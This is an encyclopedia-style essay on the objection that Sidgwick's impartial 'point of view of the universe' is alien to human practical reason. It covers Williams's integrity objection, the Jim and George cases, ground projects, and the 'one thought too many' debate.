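# The objection that a universe-wide standpoint is alien to human practical reason

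## Sidgwick's point of view of the universe and what it asks of a person

The objection that a universe-wide standpoint is alien to human practical reason is a criticism of moral theories that tell people to weigh everyone's good equally. Practical reason is the capacity to work out what to do, as distinct from what to believe. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) called this standpoint "the point of view of the universe", from which one person's good counts for no more than an equal good in anyone else's life. Bernard Williams (1929–2003), a British moral philosopher, made the best-known case against it. He argued that nobody lives from that point of view and that it cannot tell a person what to do. Utilitarians have answered him in several ways, and the dispute has since spread from how one person should live to whether humanity should accept being replaced by something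 better.

Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* appeared in 1874, and scholars usually cite the seventh edition, of 1907. It compares three ways people ordinarily decide what they ought to do, which are by their own interest, by common moral rules such as truth-telling, and by the general happiness. Sidgwick was a utilitarian, but he meant the book to be more than a defense of utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) recounts that he wanted to study the methods with the disinterested curiosity of a physicist and to put aside for a time the urgent wish to find the true one. This helps explain why he himself published the most damaging doubt about his own position.

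### Two claims and the step between them

Late in the third of the work's four books, Sidgwick puts forward two propositions that he takes as self-evident. The first is that any individual's good has no more importance than any other's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there are special grounds for expecting more good in one case than in the other. The second is that a rational being is "bound to aim at good generally", as far as his efforts can attain it, and not just at part of it. From these he deduces a maxim of benevolence, which requires each person to regard anyone else's good as much as his own, except where he judges it to be smaller, or harder to know or bring about.

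Sidgwick reaches the proposition about the universe by analogy with a single life. A prudent person does not value a pleasure less merely because it will come next year, since the good of a life is a whole and its moments are the parts. Universal good is a larger whole whose parts are the goods of separate individuals, and favouring one part for no further reason seems to him just as arbitrary. Thomas Hurka, in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, objects that the analogy lends no independent support, because an egoist can deny that everybody's good is the whole that bears on his choices.

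The proposition about the universe concerns value, or how much something matters. The proposition about rational beings concerns reasons to act. A woman may accept that a stranger's toothache is exactly as bad as her own and still ask why that should settle what she does this afternoon. Sidgwick's account of goodness leaves room for her question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a judgment about what is ultimately good need not imply any definite precept to act, or even that anyone can attain the good in question. In a review of *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, Bart Schultz reports that these two, the standpoint's most committed recent defenders, also find two distinct insights behind the maxim of benevolence. Most later critics have attacked the step from value to reasons. They can grant that a stranger's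 pain is as bad as their own and deny that this gives them a decisive reason to act.

Scholars disagree about what the step was. Robert Shaver reads the maxim as a description of how things stand from the universe's point of view, so an egoist could accept it and still decline to take that point of view. Hurka replies that Sidgwick used the phrase "the point of view of the universe" only twice in the body of the book, and in neither the maxim nor his later restatements of it. Shaver's reading would also require a further premise, that one ought to adopt that point of view, which Sidgwick never discussed. Hurka concludes that Sidgwick meant the maxim as a plain instruction to everyone to produce the most good for all. The text supports Hurka's reading better, but that reading still depends on the missing premise. Sidgwick has built it into the proposition about rational beings, and anyone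 who doubts that proposition will ask for the premise again.

Hurka objects that the maxim shifts between a weaker and a stronger claim. Nearly everyone accepts the weaker claim, that people ought to promote the general good other things equal, meaning when no weightier duty stands in the way. Sidgwick needs the stronger claim, that they ought to do so whatever else is at stake, which far fewer people accept. He cites Kant as a supporter, but Kant accepted only the weaker claim, since he did not think that benevolence justifies lying or killing. Paytas (2015) nonetheless tries to revive Sidgwick's inference in *Bound to Aim at Good Generally*, defending it against three challenges, one of which concerns partiality.

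### One child and two strangers

Suppose a mother is at the counter of a late-night pharmacy that has one bottle of children's painkiller left. It holds enough to treat either her twelve-year-old son's earache for the night or the earaches of two toddlers whose father is next in the queue. She has never met that family. All three children are in equal pain, and nobody else can help.

Everyone in the shop has a reason to want less pain, and this reason favours the two toddlers over the one boy. Philosophers call a reason that everyone shares agent-neutral. The mother also has an agent-relative reason, one that refers back to her, because the boy is her son. The father likewise has an agent-relative reason to favour his own children. The shop assistant has neither of these agent-relative reasons.

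Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, judged impartially, and utilitarianism is the version that counts only well-being. The core of consequentialism is that knowingly making the world worse than one could have made it is always wrong, which Sidgwick's student G. E. Moore, Hurka notes, found self-evident. For a consequentialist of this kind, "he is my son" carries no basic weight. It may matter indirectly, because the mother knows the boy's allergies, or because he will feel betrayed if she comes home with nothing. But those are further facts about the outcome, which the assistant could in principle take into account as well as she could.

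Sidgwick relied heavily on facts of this sort. He wrote that even with a view to universal good, each person ought in practice to concern himself chiefly with a limited number of people, generally in proportion to how closely they are connected to him. So a person who accepts the standpoint need not treat her family as strangers, but she must give up the thought that their being her family is enough to justify favouring them. Her partiality is justified only as long as it serves the general good.

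How much the policy leaves her depends on circumstances, and Sidgwick conceded that it leaves less than ordinary morality does. Utilitarianism, he wrote, is "more rigid than Common Sense" in requiring people to sacrifice their private interests. He also thought common sense would come to agree. He believed a "plain man" would unhesitatingly say no if asked whether he might rightly seek his own happiness when this would certainly deprive someone else of a greater happiness, with no gain to any third person. Hurka points out that Sidgwick gave no evidence for this, and doubts it. Taken literally, the maxim obliges people to give up their own good whenever someone else would gain even slightly more, and many people would reject that as too strict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept the severity. In Schultz's summary, they think that Sidgwick relied too much on indirect justifications, and that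 on better factual assumptions his principles call for large sacrifices to relieve extreme poverty. Sidgwick's reason for concentrating on one's own household weakens if a bank transfer can reliably do more for a distant stranger than for the household.

### The dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick never claimed to have shown that a person must live by the point of view of the universe. In his concluding chapter he calls the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental". Each person, he says, is concerned with the quality of his own existence in a way that he is not concerned with anyone else's, and Sidgwick did not see how to prove that this difference should not determine a person's ultimate end.

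What the utilitarian can prove to an egoist therefore depends on what the egoist claims. If he says that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, Sidgwick can answer that an equal happiness in another life must be an equal part of the good. If he says only that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end, no argument will change his mind, and the utilitarian can only show him how often decent conduct serves his own happiness.

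But egoism is open to a similar challenge. One can ask the egoist why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. If the self is only a connected series of feelings, as Hume's followers hold, why should one part of the series be concerned with another part any more than with some other series? Sidgwick raised the question but did not pursue it, because by common sense no one needs reasons to look after himself. Still, the question makes it hard for a critic to keep prudence while rejecting benevolence merely because a person can intelligibly ask "why should I?"

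Sidgwick found two principles apparently self-evident: that each person should pursue his own greatest good, and that each should pursue the good of all. Sometimes a person cannot do both, and Sidgwick called this conflict the dualism of practical reason. He says that even someone who finds benevolence self-evident may think it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end, and adds that he holds this view himself. Unless someone could show that the two principles harmonize, morality would not be completely rational.

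A God who rewarded duty would bring duty and self-interest into harmony. Sidgwick looked for an intuition that such a God exists, as clear as his intuition that he ought to serve the general happiness, and reported that he had none. He also looked for evidence, helping to found the Society for Psychical Research in 1882. He and his wife Eleanor spent years investigating whether people survive death, which they thought a vital support for morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the findings were less conclusive than they had hoped. It is doubtful that better findings would have solved the problem. Hurka reports that Moore and C. D. Broad were baffled by the idea that heaven could solve it, because even if the two principles then picked out the same acts, they would still give competing explanations of why those acts are right.

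Sidgwick thought that if duty and self-interest could not be reconciled, people would have to give up the hope of rationalising morality completely, but would have no reason to abandon morality itself. Duty and interest mostly agree, and sympathy and upbringing would still lead people to act morally. In the rarer cases of conflict, practical reason, "being divided against itself, would cease to be a motive on either side", and people would act on whichever non-rational impulses were stronger.

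So Sidgwick, who named the standpoint, did not prove that it has authority over how a person lives. His doubt differs from the one that Williams and others later raised. In his final chapter, the good of all conflicts only with the agent's own happiness. The mother at the pharmacy is pursuing neither. She wants her son to be well, but not as a means to the general good or to her own, and she might gladly take the earache herself. Sidgwick discussed duties to family at length, but he held that they rest in the end on the general good, so he did not treat an attachment like hers as a third consideration in the final conflict. Much of the later criticism starts from such attachments.

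### What "alien" may mean

Critics who call the standpoint alien to human beings may be making any of three charges, and evidence for one often does not support another.

Critics who call the point of view of the universe alien may mean that no human being can adopt it. That looks false, because anyone who admits that a stranger's toothache hurts as much as her own has adopted it, if only for a moment. It is more plausible that nobody can maintain it through a day of ordinary choices. But Sidgwick expected people to attend mostly to those around them, so he could concede this and keep both of his propositions.

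They may mean that people can take up the standpoint but that it gives them no reasons to act. The mother sees that two children's pain is worse than one child's, but seeing this doesn't answer her question about the bottle. This objection is aimed at the step from value to reasons. With his dualism, Sidgwick concedes only part of it, because he never doubted that benevolence gives people reasons, only that he could prove those reasons supreme.

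Critics may instead mean that people can take up the standpoint but that living by it destroys what makes their lives worth living, such as friendships or work they care about for its own sake. A consequentialist can reply that ruined lives are a bad outcome, so anyone judging impartially should advise against living that way. Whether or not this reply succeeds, it doesn't answer someone who denies that impartial judgments give people reasons at all.

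The replacement of humanity by other beings, artificial or not, is a hard case for everyone in this dispute. Sidgwick's universal good combines the goods of all "human—or sentient—existences", and he favoured counting every being capable of pleasure and pain, so being human gives a life no extra weight. If the successors' lives would hold more good than ours, a person reasoning from the point of view of the universe has no evident reason to prefer that humanity continue. A person who does prefer it has to explain why attachment to our own kind should count against better lives.

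## 1973: Jim, George and the objection from integrity

Sidgwick set the good of all against the agent's own happiness and could not prove that either should prevail. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams wrote about people whose strongest motives aim at neither. The essay is the second half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart wrote the first half, which defends utilitarianism. Williams's best-known argument in the essay, called the integrity objection, is that utilitarians cannot make sense of how a person's actions come from what that person most seriously believes in. His main target is the utilitarian who, like Smart, judges each act directly by its results. Utilitarians who instead judge rules or character by their results have a further reply, which other philosophers developed in the 1980s.

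### Two offers

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife supports the family, and the resulting strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept, because he opposes such warfare. The older man is not keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. If George refuses, the post will go to a contemporary of his who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older man is making the offer partly because this rival alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

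Jim, on a botanical expedition, arrives by accident in the central square of a small South American town. Soldiers have tied twenty local people against a wall and are about to shoot them. Their captain explains that he picked the captives at random, to discourage further protests against the government. Since Jim is an honoured foreign visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of killing one captive himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers. The captives and the other villagers understand the offer and are begging him to take it.

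Williams thinks a utilitarian must say that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot, and must find both answers obvious. He disagrees about George. He supposes that the utilitarian is "probably right" about Jim, but denies that one can find this out just by asking the utilitarian's questions.

### From outcomes to negative responsibility

Consequentialists, as Williams describes them, hold that value lies ultimately in states of affairs, meaning ways the world might be. One can reject consequentialism without holding that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Suppose that if a man keeps his promise, several other people will break theirs as a result. One can think the world is better when more promises are kept and still think this man ought to keep his, because his own promise is his business in a way that other people's are not.

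If value lies only in states of affairs, it cannot matter in itself how they come about, so a death that Jim causes counts the same as one he fails to prevent. Williams calls this negative responsibility, the doctrine that one is as responsible for what one fails to prevent as for what one does. He sees it as impartiality carried to an extreme. Many moral outlooks hold that it makes no difference, in itself, whether a benefit comes to me or to you. Consequentialists extend this principle to who produces the benefit or harm.

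Williams does not deny that Jim would bear some responsibility if he refused. The captives' relatives could truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the deaths. But Jim would not have made Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he said that Jim had left him no alternative. Describing the killings as something Jim brings about through Pedro leaves out Pedro's own intentions.

Williams relies on the distinction between one person's projects and another's, where a project is an aim that a person is involved in for its own sake. The deaths are part of the captain's and Pedro's plans, and Jim has to decide what to do about a situation that their projects have created. Williams does not rely on the familiar distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which he thinks is important but unclear, and liable to give way in difficult cases like this one. Nor could Jim decently say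 that the shooting was none of his business.

### How much a bad conscience weighs

A utilitarian who dislikes these answers may look for further effects that would change the result. George might be wretched in the laboratory, and Jim might never get over having shot a man. Williams argues that a consistent utilitarian should give such feelings no weight. If shooting one captive has the best outcome when the feelings are left aside, then by utilitarian standards Jim does nothing wrong in shooting, and any guilt he feels about it rests on a mistake.

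A utilitarian can answer that pain counts whatever belief causes it. Williams responds by imagining a society in which most citizens detest a small racial minority that does them no particular harm. Their discomfort at its presence is real, and if they are numerous and prejudiced enough, counting it could favour removing the minority. To avoid that result, a utilitarian will want to disregard any pain that people suffer only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards, but that would also mean disregarding Jim's and George's distress.

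A utilitarian can count such pains and accept that the bigots' discomfort counts for something too. This would hardly justify Jim in refusing, since one man's distress is small beside nineteen lives. It could justify George in refusing, because his feelings are a larger part of what is at stake. Even a utilitarian who disregards the pains themselves must count some of their effects. If George becomes so depressed that his children suffer, their suffering does not rest on a mistaken moral view. So a utilitarian need not send George to the laboratory in every version of the story. But the utilitarian's reason for keeping him out would be the damage his misery does, whereas George refused because the work is wrong.

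Williams takes less seriously the idea that either man might set a bad example, because Jim's predicament is too unusual for others to copy and George's decision is too private.

Utilitarians may also accuse Jim of self-indulgent squeamishness. Williams grants that the accusation is unsettling, but he thinks it points to nothing Jim has overlooked. To accept it, Jim would have to treat his revulsion as just an unpleasant experience, like nausea, when to him it is a sign that killing this man would be wrong. If he did treat it that way, it would count for almost nothing and the argument would be over. Otherwise, he still has to work out whether the killing would be wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't help him do that. Williams thinks that anyone who came to regard his moral feelings as events outside his moral self would lose his sense of who he is. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and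 moral self-indulgence*, he notes how readily the charge fits a person who says that others will no doubt bring evil about, but at least it will not come about through him.

### Projects, commitments and the utilitarian agent

A utilitarian's general aim is to bring about the best outcomes, and good outcomes consist largely of people getting what they want. If people wanted only the best outcome, there would be no other desires for a utilitarian to satisfy, so the aim requires people to have other projects. Many of these are desires for things for oneself, one's family or one's friends. Others are intellectual or artistic pursuits, or support for a cause, such as the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. Some come from a general disposition, such as a hatred of cruelty or killing.

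A utilitarian might leave causes and moral dispositions out of the sum, because they already refer to other people's interests. Williams replies that this would leave people with only selfish wants and "impersonally benevolent happiness-management". He adds that it would be bad psychology, because people are often happiest when they are absorbed in something other than happiness. Williams uses the term "commitments" for projects with which a person deeply identifies. One can be committed to a person, an institution, a career, one's own genius, or the pursuit of danger. He suggests that people with commitments may be happier, at least in the sense that they are less likely to break down or kill themselves. If so, utilitarians have good reason to be glad that such people exist.

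But when a utilitarian with commitments decides what to do, his own commitments count in the sum as just one set of satisfactions among all those he can affect. The result depends on what everyone else wants, including people whose wants are vile. The captain's plan determines what Jim must do just as firmly as a good man's plan might, and the rival's zeal determines what George must do. If the rival were lazy, George would have less reason to take the job, though he and his convictions would be the same.

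Williams thinks that, for many projects, one can reasonably tell a person that his satisfaction was counted in the sum but outweighed by other people's. But he calls it "absurd" to demand that a person simply step aside from a commitment. George opposes these weapons, and his actions concerning them come from that opposition. If he takes the job because the sum favours it, his action no longer comes from his own conviction, and he becomes a channel between everyone's projects and the best outcome. Williams says this alienates a person from his own actions and is "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

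Williams thinks the utilitarian cannot meet the objection by counting how unhappy a man would be if he abandoned a central commitment. Once George regards his opposition to the weapons as a source of satisfaction, to be given up when the gain is large enough, he no longer holds it as a commitment.

Some of these steps are weaker than others. Utilitarians need people to have projects, but not necessarily commitments, since a population that wanted only warmth, food and light entertainment would still have desires to satisfy. And even if committed people are happier, a particular utilitarian might do more good by staying free of commitments while most other people have them. The objection can survive both points, because its last step concerns only whether George can treat his opposition to the weapons as one satisfaction among many and still hold it in the way he did.

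Williams sides with the utilitarian about Jim, but he explains why mostly by raising questions. He asks how far a powerful objection to killing people is an application of an objection to their being killed. If it largely is, Jim's own conviction may favour shooting. Williams also asks how much it matters that the people in danger are actual and present. He thinks a considered decision should begin by trying to understand one's reactions, not by discarding them or merely adding them to the utilitarian calculation. Jim may have no time for this, and the sight of the captives may simply move him to act. Williams suspects that acting in this way is very often an excellent thing.

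### What kind of objection it is

R. M. Hare, a utilitarian who had taught Williams at Oxford, took the two stories as counter-examples meant to refute utilitarianism by showing that it gives wrong answers. Williams's concession about Jim makes this reading hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) quotes Williams's later remark that what readers hear in the two stories is not "the sound of a principle being dented by an intuition". Williams does think that George should refuse, but he reaches that verdict through his objection and does not offer it as evidence against utilitarianism.

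*On the Wrong Track*, a paper on moral psychology, takes Williams's point about Jim to be that the choice should be agonising, whereas a utilitarian makes it look easy. Most healthy people do seem to find such choices hard in the way Williams described. But that is not by itself an argument against utilitarianism, because a surgeon may agonise over an amputation that is plainly necessary. Williams also needs to claim that Jim's agony responds to a real consideration that the utilitarian has left out.

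Many readers have taken Williams to mean that utilitarians ask too much. Samuel Scheffler, for example, drew from the objection a permission for people to favour their own projects. The 1973 text gives this reading little support. Williams says that how to limit an apparently boundless duty to improve the world is a real question, but one that does not bear directly on cases like Jim's. George's story fits the reading even less well, because the job that the utilitarian tells him to take would bring him a salary and some relief for his family. He would, however, have to give up his refusal to take any part in making such weapons.

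According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fault lies in the utilitarian picture of agency. A person who deliberates asks "What shall I do?", and "anyone" cannot replace "I" in that question. Integrity, on this account, is the ability to originate actions from one's own purposes, and so to be more than a conduit for other people's. If everybody gave up every project except maximising utility, no separate agents would remain, and humanity would be more like a swarm of bees.

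The part about the bees goes too far. Watanabe (渡辺), in *Bernard Williams' Critique of Utilitarianism Reconsidered*, remarks that people who act as utilitarian coordinators are presumably still agents. If George adds up everyone's interests and then takes the job, he has made his own decision. Watanabe thinks the trouble is a gap between two viewpoints. From inside his own convictions, George can see a value in staying true to them, but from the impartial viewpoint he can see only the satisfaction he would get from refusing. This explains the passages on alienation well without requiring Watanabe to say that utilitarians cannot act.

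The objection also has a psychological version. Being committed to something partly means being unwilling to consider giving it up as one option among others. Earlier in the essay Williams describes a man for whom certain acts are unthinkable; they may never occur to him, and he would think it dishonourable even to consider them. A utilitarian can't rule anything out in this way. She must be ready to give up any project if the calculation requires it, and she is not allowed to value a project more because it is hers. So a person who fully accepts utilitarianism can have strong preferences but no commitments. Committed people sometimes give way, as Jim perhaps should, but they must then question something that normally sets the limits of their thinking, whereas a utilitarian only has to do one more calculation. This fits Williams's question of how a man could come to regard the project round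 which he has built his life as "one satisfaction among others, and a dispensable one".

In the most recent interpretation, a master's thesis titled *The Meaning of Integrity*, Marshall (2025) argues that the objection concerns the authority of impartial theories over a person's own ethical judgments. On his account, people have integrity if their motives are their own and last long enough to deliberate from. It is not a virtue that people have in degrees, like courage. Commitments are motives in which a person judges something to be ethically important. Someone choosing between two pork dishes she likes can trade one for the other without loss, but a vegetarian who objects to killing animals cannot treat the pork as a matter of taste.

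Marshall finds the same argument in Williams's 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency". Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia or his fleet will never sail for Troy. Even if he has no better option, his obligation to her remains although something else outweighed it, and his anguish afterwards need not mean that he thinks he chose wrongly. Jim might likewise be right to shoot and still be right to think that he has done something terrible. A utilitarian can agree that it is useful for people to feel this way about killing, but she cannot agree that the feeling responds to a reason that the better outcome did not cancel. Marshall's reading explains Williams's concession about Jim, which the demandingness reading does not. It also gives the objection a narrower basis than Williams did. Marshall ties commitments to ethical judgments that go beyond self-interest, but Williams's list of commitments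 includes one's own genius and the pursuit of danger. A mountaineer may have built her life around climbing without judging that anyone ought to climb.

### The direct replies

Several critics have accused Williams of defending egoism. Watanabe cites David Brink and John Harris, who object to using something as personal as an agent's own projects to resist a decision made for everyone's benefit. The charge does not fit George, whose project is to see an end to a kind of warfare and would earn him no money. A related but more serious complaint is that vicious people have commitments too. In Williams's imaginary society, a citizen might have built his life around driving out the minority. He would identify with that cause as deeply as George does with his, and demanding that he step aside from it would alienate him from his actions just as much.

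How much this matters depends partly on what integrity is. Miller reports in *Integrity* that philosophers have had difficulty agreeing about this. Some take it to be purely formal consistency, others connect it mainly with a person's identity, and others think it involves moral requirements, which may be subjective or objective. If integrity requires having the right values, the bigot lacks it. Williams's sense is much closer to identity, so the bigot has it. Williams can accept this, since he never claimed that integrity justifies whatever a person does from it. Marshall's interpretation and the psychological version are both claims about how people relate to their convictions, good or bad, so the bigot is not a counterexample to either. The bigot is a greater problem for Watanabe. If there is value in George's staying true to his convictions, is there also value in the bigot's staying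 true to his? If there is, it is strange to criticize utilitarians for missing it. If there isn't, the value in George's case must come partly from his being right about the weapons.

Harris and Nancy Davis defended negative responsibility as a natural part of ethical thinking. They have a point, because someone who walks past a child drowning in a pond, when they could easily save the child, is responsible for the death. But Williams had already granted that the captives' relatives could reproach Jim. He was attacking the stronger claim that Jim is *just as* responsible for Pedro's actions as for his own, and the pond example does not establish that.

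In *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality* (2000), Elizabeth Ashford turns Williams's appeal to integrity against him. She argues that a valuable kind of integrity commits people, as the world now is, to extremely demanding obligations, and that this holds on any plausible account of morality, including Williams's own. Suppose a man thinks of himself as someone who would never ignore a person in desperate need, but can keep thinking so only by avoiding learning how many such people there are and how cheaply he could help them. He lacks the valuable kind of integrity, because it requires his view of himself to fit the facts.

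This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that Williams's complaint was about the size of utilitarian demands. If every plausible morality is very demanding in a world with so much poverty, utilitarians are not specially at fault. *Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness*, which takes Ashford's argument as its test case, disputes the comparison between rescuing a particular person on the spot and a general obligation to humanity, and denies that the comparison shows morality to be highly demanding. But Ashford's argument does little against the psychological version of the objection or Marshall's interpretation. The man who faces the facts may give away most of what he has because he cannot bear to ignore people in need. He is then acting from his own conviction, and has not had to regard it as one satisfaction among others.

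A person's deepest commitment may be to the general good. A doctor might organise her life round relieving as much suffering as she can, and be ready to leave her hospital tomorrow for a desk job that saved more lives. When she follows the utilitarian calculation, she acts from her own conviction and is not alienated from anything. Williams himself counts the pursuit of the best outcome as a project that a person can have. Her example refutes the strong form of the claim that utilitarians cannot really be agents, but not the psychological version, which implies that such a person would have only this one commitment and be willing to give up everything else for its sake, including her marriage. She may agree, and say that the world would be better with more people like her.

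Marshall thinks that the objection does not apply to a thoroughgoing utilitarian. For most people utilitarianism is at best one commitment among several, and it has no authority to cancel the rest. This seems right, and it limits what Williams can claim. He has no argument in these pages that would move the doctor, though she has none that would move George either if she can only say that sharing her commitment would change his view. Utilitarians mean their principle to apply even to people who do not accept it, so they owe George a reason to put the sum above his conviction. Later in the decade, Williams took up the question of whether there can be a reason that connects with nothing a person already cares about.

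The captives have a more immediate complaint. They are begging Jim to shoot, and his moral identity is of no use to them. All twenty die if he refuses, but if he accepts, each has a nineteen in twenty chance of going home before he has picked anyone. Jim could defend the shooting to every one of them without mentioning the sum of happiness, since each is better off with the offer than without it. So one need not be a utilitarian to think that he should accept, and Williams roughly agrees that he should. Williams says that the captives "quite properly" have no interest in Jim's integrity, whereas George's wife has some reason to be interested in George's. The captives' pleas would be an objection to Williams if he thought that Jim should refuse, but they are no objection to the view that Jim's reluctance responds to a real reason, because the captives need him to shoot, not to find it easy.

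The same thought is more awkward in George's case. If the rival's zeal produces a deadlier weapon, George's scruples will have done as little for the people it kills as Jim's would do for the captives. Unlike the captives, these people are not standing in front of him, and nobody knows who they are or whether they will ever exist. Williams left open how much the presence of the people in danger should count, and his verdict on George depends on the answer. It would help George's case that the rival's extra zeal may never harm anyone, but a utilitarian can include that probability in the calculation.

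## 1976: Personal projects, love and "one thought too many"

In *Persons, character and morality* (1976), Williams went further than the case of George, who stood to lose one central conviction, and asked what happens when impartial morality requires a person to give up whatever makes him want to be alive. He also extended his attack beyond utilitarianism. The essay opens with philosophers inspired by Kant, among them John Rawls, Thomas Nagel and Charles Fried, who oppose utilitarianism but still expect people to decide moral questions impartially. Reviewing the collection that contains the essay for the London Review of Books, Stuart Hampshire described much of it as an onslaught on Kant's idea that morality makes identical claims on everyone, whatever their sentiments, characters or circumstances.

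### What gives a person a reason to go on

People have many desires only on the assumption that they will be alive. A man may want a warm coat for January, but he does not want to live until January in order to wear it. Other desires give people a reason to live. A woman may want to stay alive partly to see her daughter grow up, or to finish a dictionary she has worked on for twenty years. Williams calls desires like hers categorical. A ground project is a project, or a set of projects, that gives someone a reason to go on living and gives their life meaning.

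As Adrian Piper notes in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, Williams thinks such desires ordinarily form within the same dispositions that make up a commitment to morality, but he allows that a ground project can conflict radically with morality. A ground project need not be selfish, and it may even require self-sacrifice. Nor does it need to be impressive. Williams says that quite everyday concerns can keep a person going, and that one good sign that a life has a point is that the question of its point never comes up. Most people have several such projects, so losing one seldom leaves them with nothing to live for. Thomas, in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2024), takes ground projects to make up a person's practical identity, which a person of mature character expresses in their actions.

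Williams argues that it can become unreasonable to ask a man to give up his ground projects for the sake of an impartially well-ordered world, because without them he would have no interest in being in that world. Utilitarians ask this of him whenever giving up his projects would increase total utility. Williams thinks Kantians do somewhat better, but they too must say that impartial morality takes priority when a project really conflicts with it.

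According to *Critique of deontology and utilitarianism* (2023), a course handout on the essay, Williams thinks utilitarians obscure the distinction between my projects and yours, while Kantians obscure the very notion of *my* projects. In Rawls's thought experiment of the original position, for instance, people choose principles of justice while ignoring their own tastes and commitments. Williams objects that someone who was only such a chooser would have no motive to go on living. He also rejects the picture of a life as a rectangle that a rational person should fill in as well as possible. Whether a life continues is partly up to the person living it, and she has to decide that from her present standpoint, with her present desires.

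Sidgwick's question about why people should care about their own futures came up again in the 1970s, when Derek Parfit argued that a person's identity over time consists in psychological connections that come in degrees. On that view, my distant future self may be almost a different person, and the boundary between lives may matter less than people think. Williams replies that much of morality cannot work by degrees. If I promise something to a man who then changes a great deal, I cannot keep the promise only to the degree that he is still the same man. Williams also holds that I look forward to my future from the projects I have now, rather than by picking out some later person and checking how closely he resembles me.

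The argument about ground projects leaves out the people whose interests conflict with the agent's project. Suppose a pianist who lives for music can free a stranger from burning wreckage only by ruining his hands. If he walks away, he keeps what he lives for, but the stranger dies and loses all her own ground projects. Many people would think he ought to help. Williams can agree, since he says only that the demand to give up a ground project can become unreasonable at some point, and the pianist may find something else to live for. But Williams doesn't say how to tell when that point has come. A Kantian may also deny that a demand becomes unreasonable just because the person who faces it has no motive left to meet it. That reply assumes that people can have reasons unconnected to any of their motives, which Williams soon went on to deny.

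### A wife and a stranger

Williams took his most famous example from Fried's *An Anatomy of Values* (1970). A man can save only one of two people in equal peril, at no risk to himself, and one of them is his wife. Fried thought it absurd to make him toss a coin, but still wanted to show that saving his wife is not unfair to the other person. As Daniel Callcut reconstructs the argument, no impartial reason favours either of them, so the man may act on his partial reasons. It is only by chance that his wife is one of the two, and the other person's spouse could just as easily have been the rescuer, so the outcome is no more unfair than a lottery.

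Williams accepts that the man should save his wife, but objects to what Fried's defence implies about the man's thinking. If the man acts on that defence, his thought, fully spelled out, is that this is his wife *and that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife*. The italicised part is the "one thought too many". Williams remarks that some people, such as the wife, might have hoped he would think only that she was his wife.

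Williams's man has nothing to calculate. The principle he consults allows him to save his wife, which is exactly what he wants to do, and his mistake seems to be consulting it at all. Callcut finds two worries here. The first is psychological: a man who really loves his wife may be unable to stop and consider whether he is allowed to save her. The second, which Callcut thinks matters more to Williams, is that even if he can, the thought is too cold and detached to fit an ideal of love. People often retell the story as one about arithmetic. Times Higher Education's review of *The Variety of Values*, a collection of essays by the American philosopher Susan Wolf, describes a utilitarian who has to calculate amounts of general happiness before rescuing his wife.

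### The friend at the bedside

Michael Stocker (1976) told a similar story in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*. You are in hospital recovering from a long illness, bored and restless, when Smith visits you again. You thank him warmly for crossing town to cheer you up. He says he was only doing his duty, and you take this for modesty. As you go on talking, you realise he meant it literally. He came because he thought he ought to, or because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more, and not because you are friends.

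Stocker thinks something is missing from Smith's visit, and that no modern ethical theory can supply it. In his view, people should be able to be moved by what they value and to value what moves them. A theory may explain the value of friendship by the pleasure it brings or the duties friends fulfil to each other. But someone who visits a friend for the pleasure or out of duty is not being much of a friend, and so misses the good that the theory recommends. He can keep the friendship only if he is moved by something other than what the theory counts as valuable. Stocker calls this split between motives and values "schizophrenia", using the word loosely.

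Smith lacks the motive a friend would have, whereas the husband may have the right motive and add a further thought to it. The hospital visit is therefore the clearer case of a missing motive, but the objection it raises is also easier to answer. Smith could have come because he likes you and still have stopped to help at a road accident on the way, and few patients would think less of him for that.

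The Kantian philosopher Marcia Baron (1984) generalizes this answer. She says that acting from duty partly means acting under a counterfactual condition, which is that the person would not do the thing if it were morally wrong but need not be thinking about that at the time. Peter Railton defended a consequentialist version in the same year with his story of a married couple, Juan and Linda.

### During the rescue and in calm reflection

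Baron's answer works well if Williams means only that the thought about permissibility is out of place at the moment of rescue. On this reading, the husband should jump in without consulting a principle but could properly ask about it the following week. Kantians and utilitarians can both accept that. Anyone who has to act fast, including a lifeguard who has never met the swimmer, does better without reviewing the grounds for acting.

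Even the weaker reading leaves room for disagreement about what should be in the husband's mind. Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019) presents two views. Troy Jollimore holds that the wife's danger should seem so important that it drives out every other thought. Raja Halwani calls this terrible. He is happy for the husband to act on the thought that his wife is drowning, but not for that thought to silence all others. Halwani seems right, because if the husband could reach his wife only by pulling a child off a ladder, he should notice the child.

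Susan Wolf defends a stronger reading in her essay *"One Thought Too Many": Love, Morality, and the Ordering of Commitment* (2012). She thinks the thought can be out of place even in a calm moment. Suppose the husband, safely at home, tells his wife that he has considered the matter and is satisfied that he would be permitted to save her. He isn't slow or distracted now, but she might still be dismayed to learn that his devotion depends on moral approval. For Wolf, the fault is that he always makes love conditional on moral permission. Baron's condition doesn't meet this objection, because it keeps the same ordering of commitments that Wolf finds unattractive.

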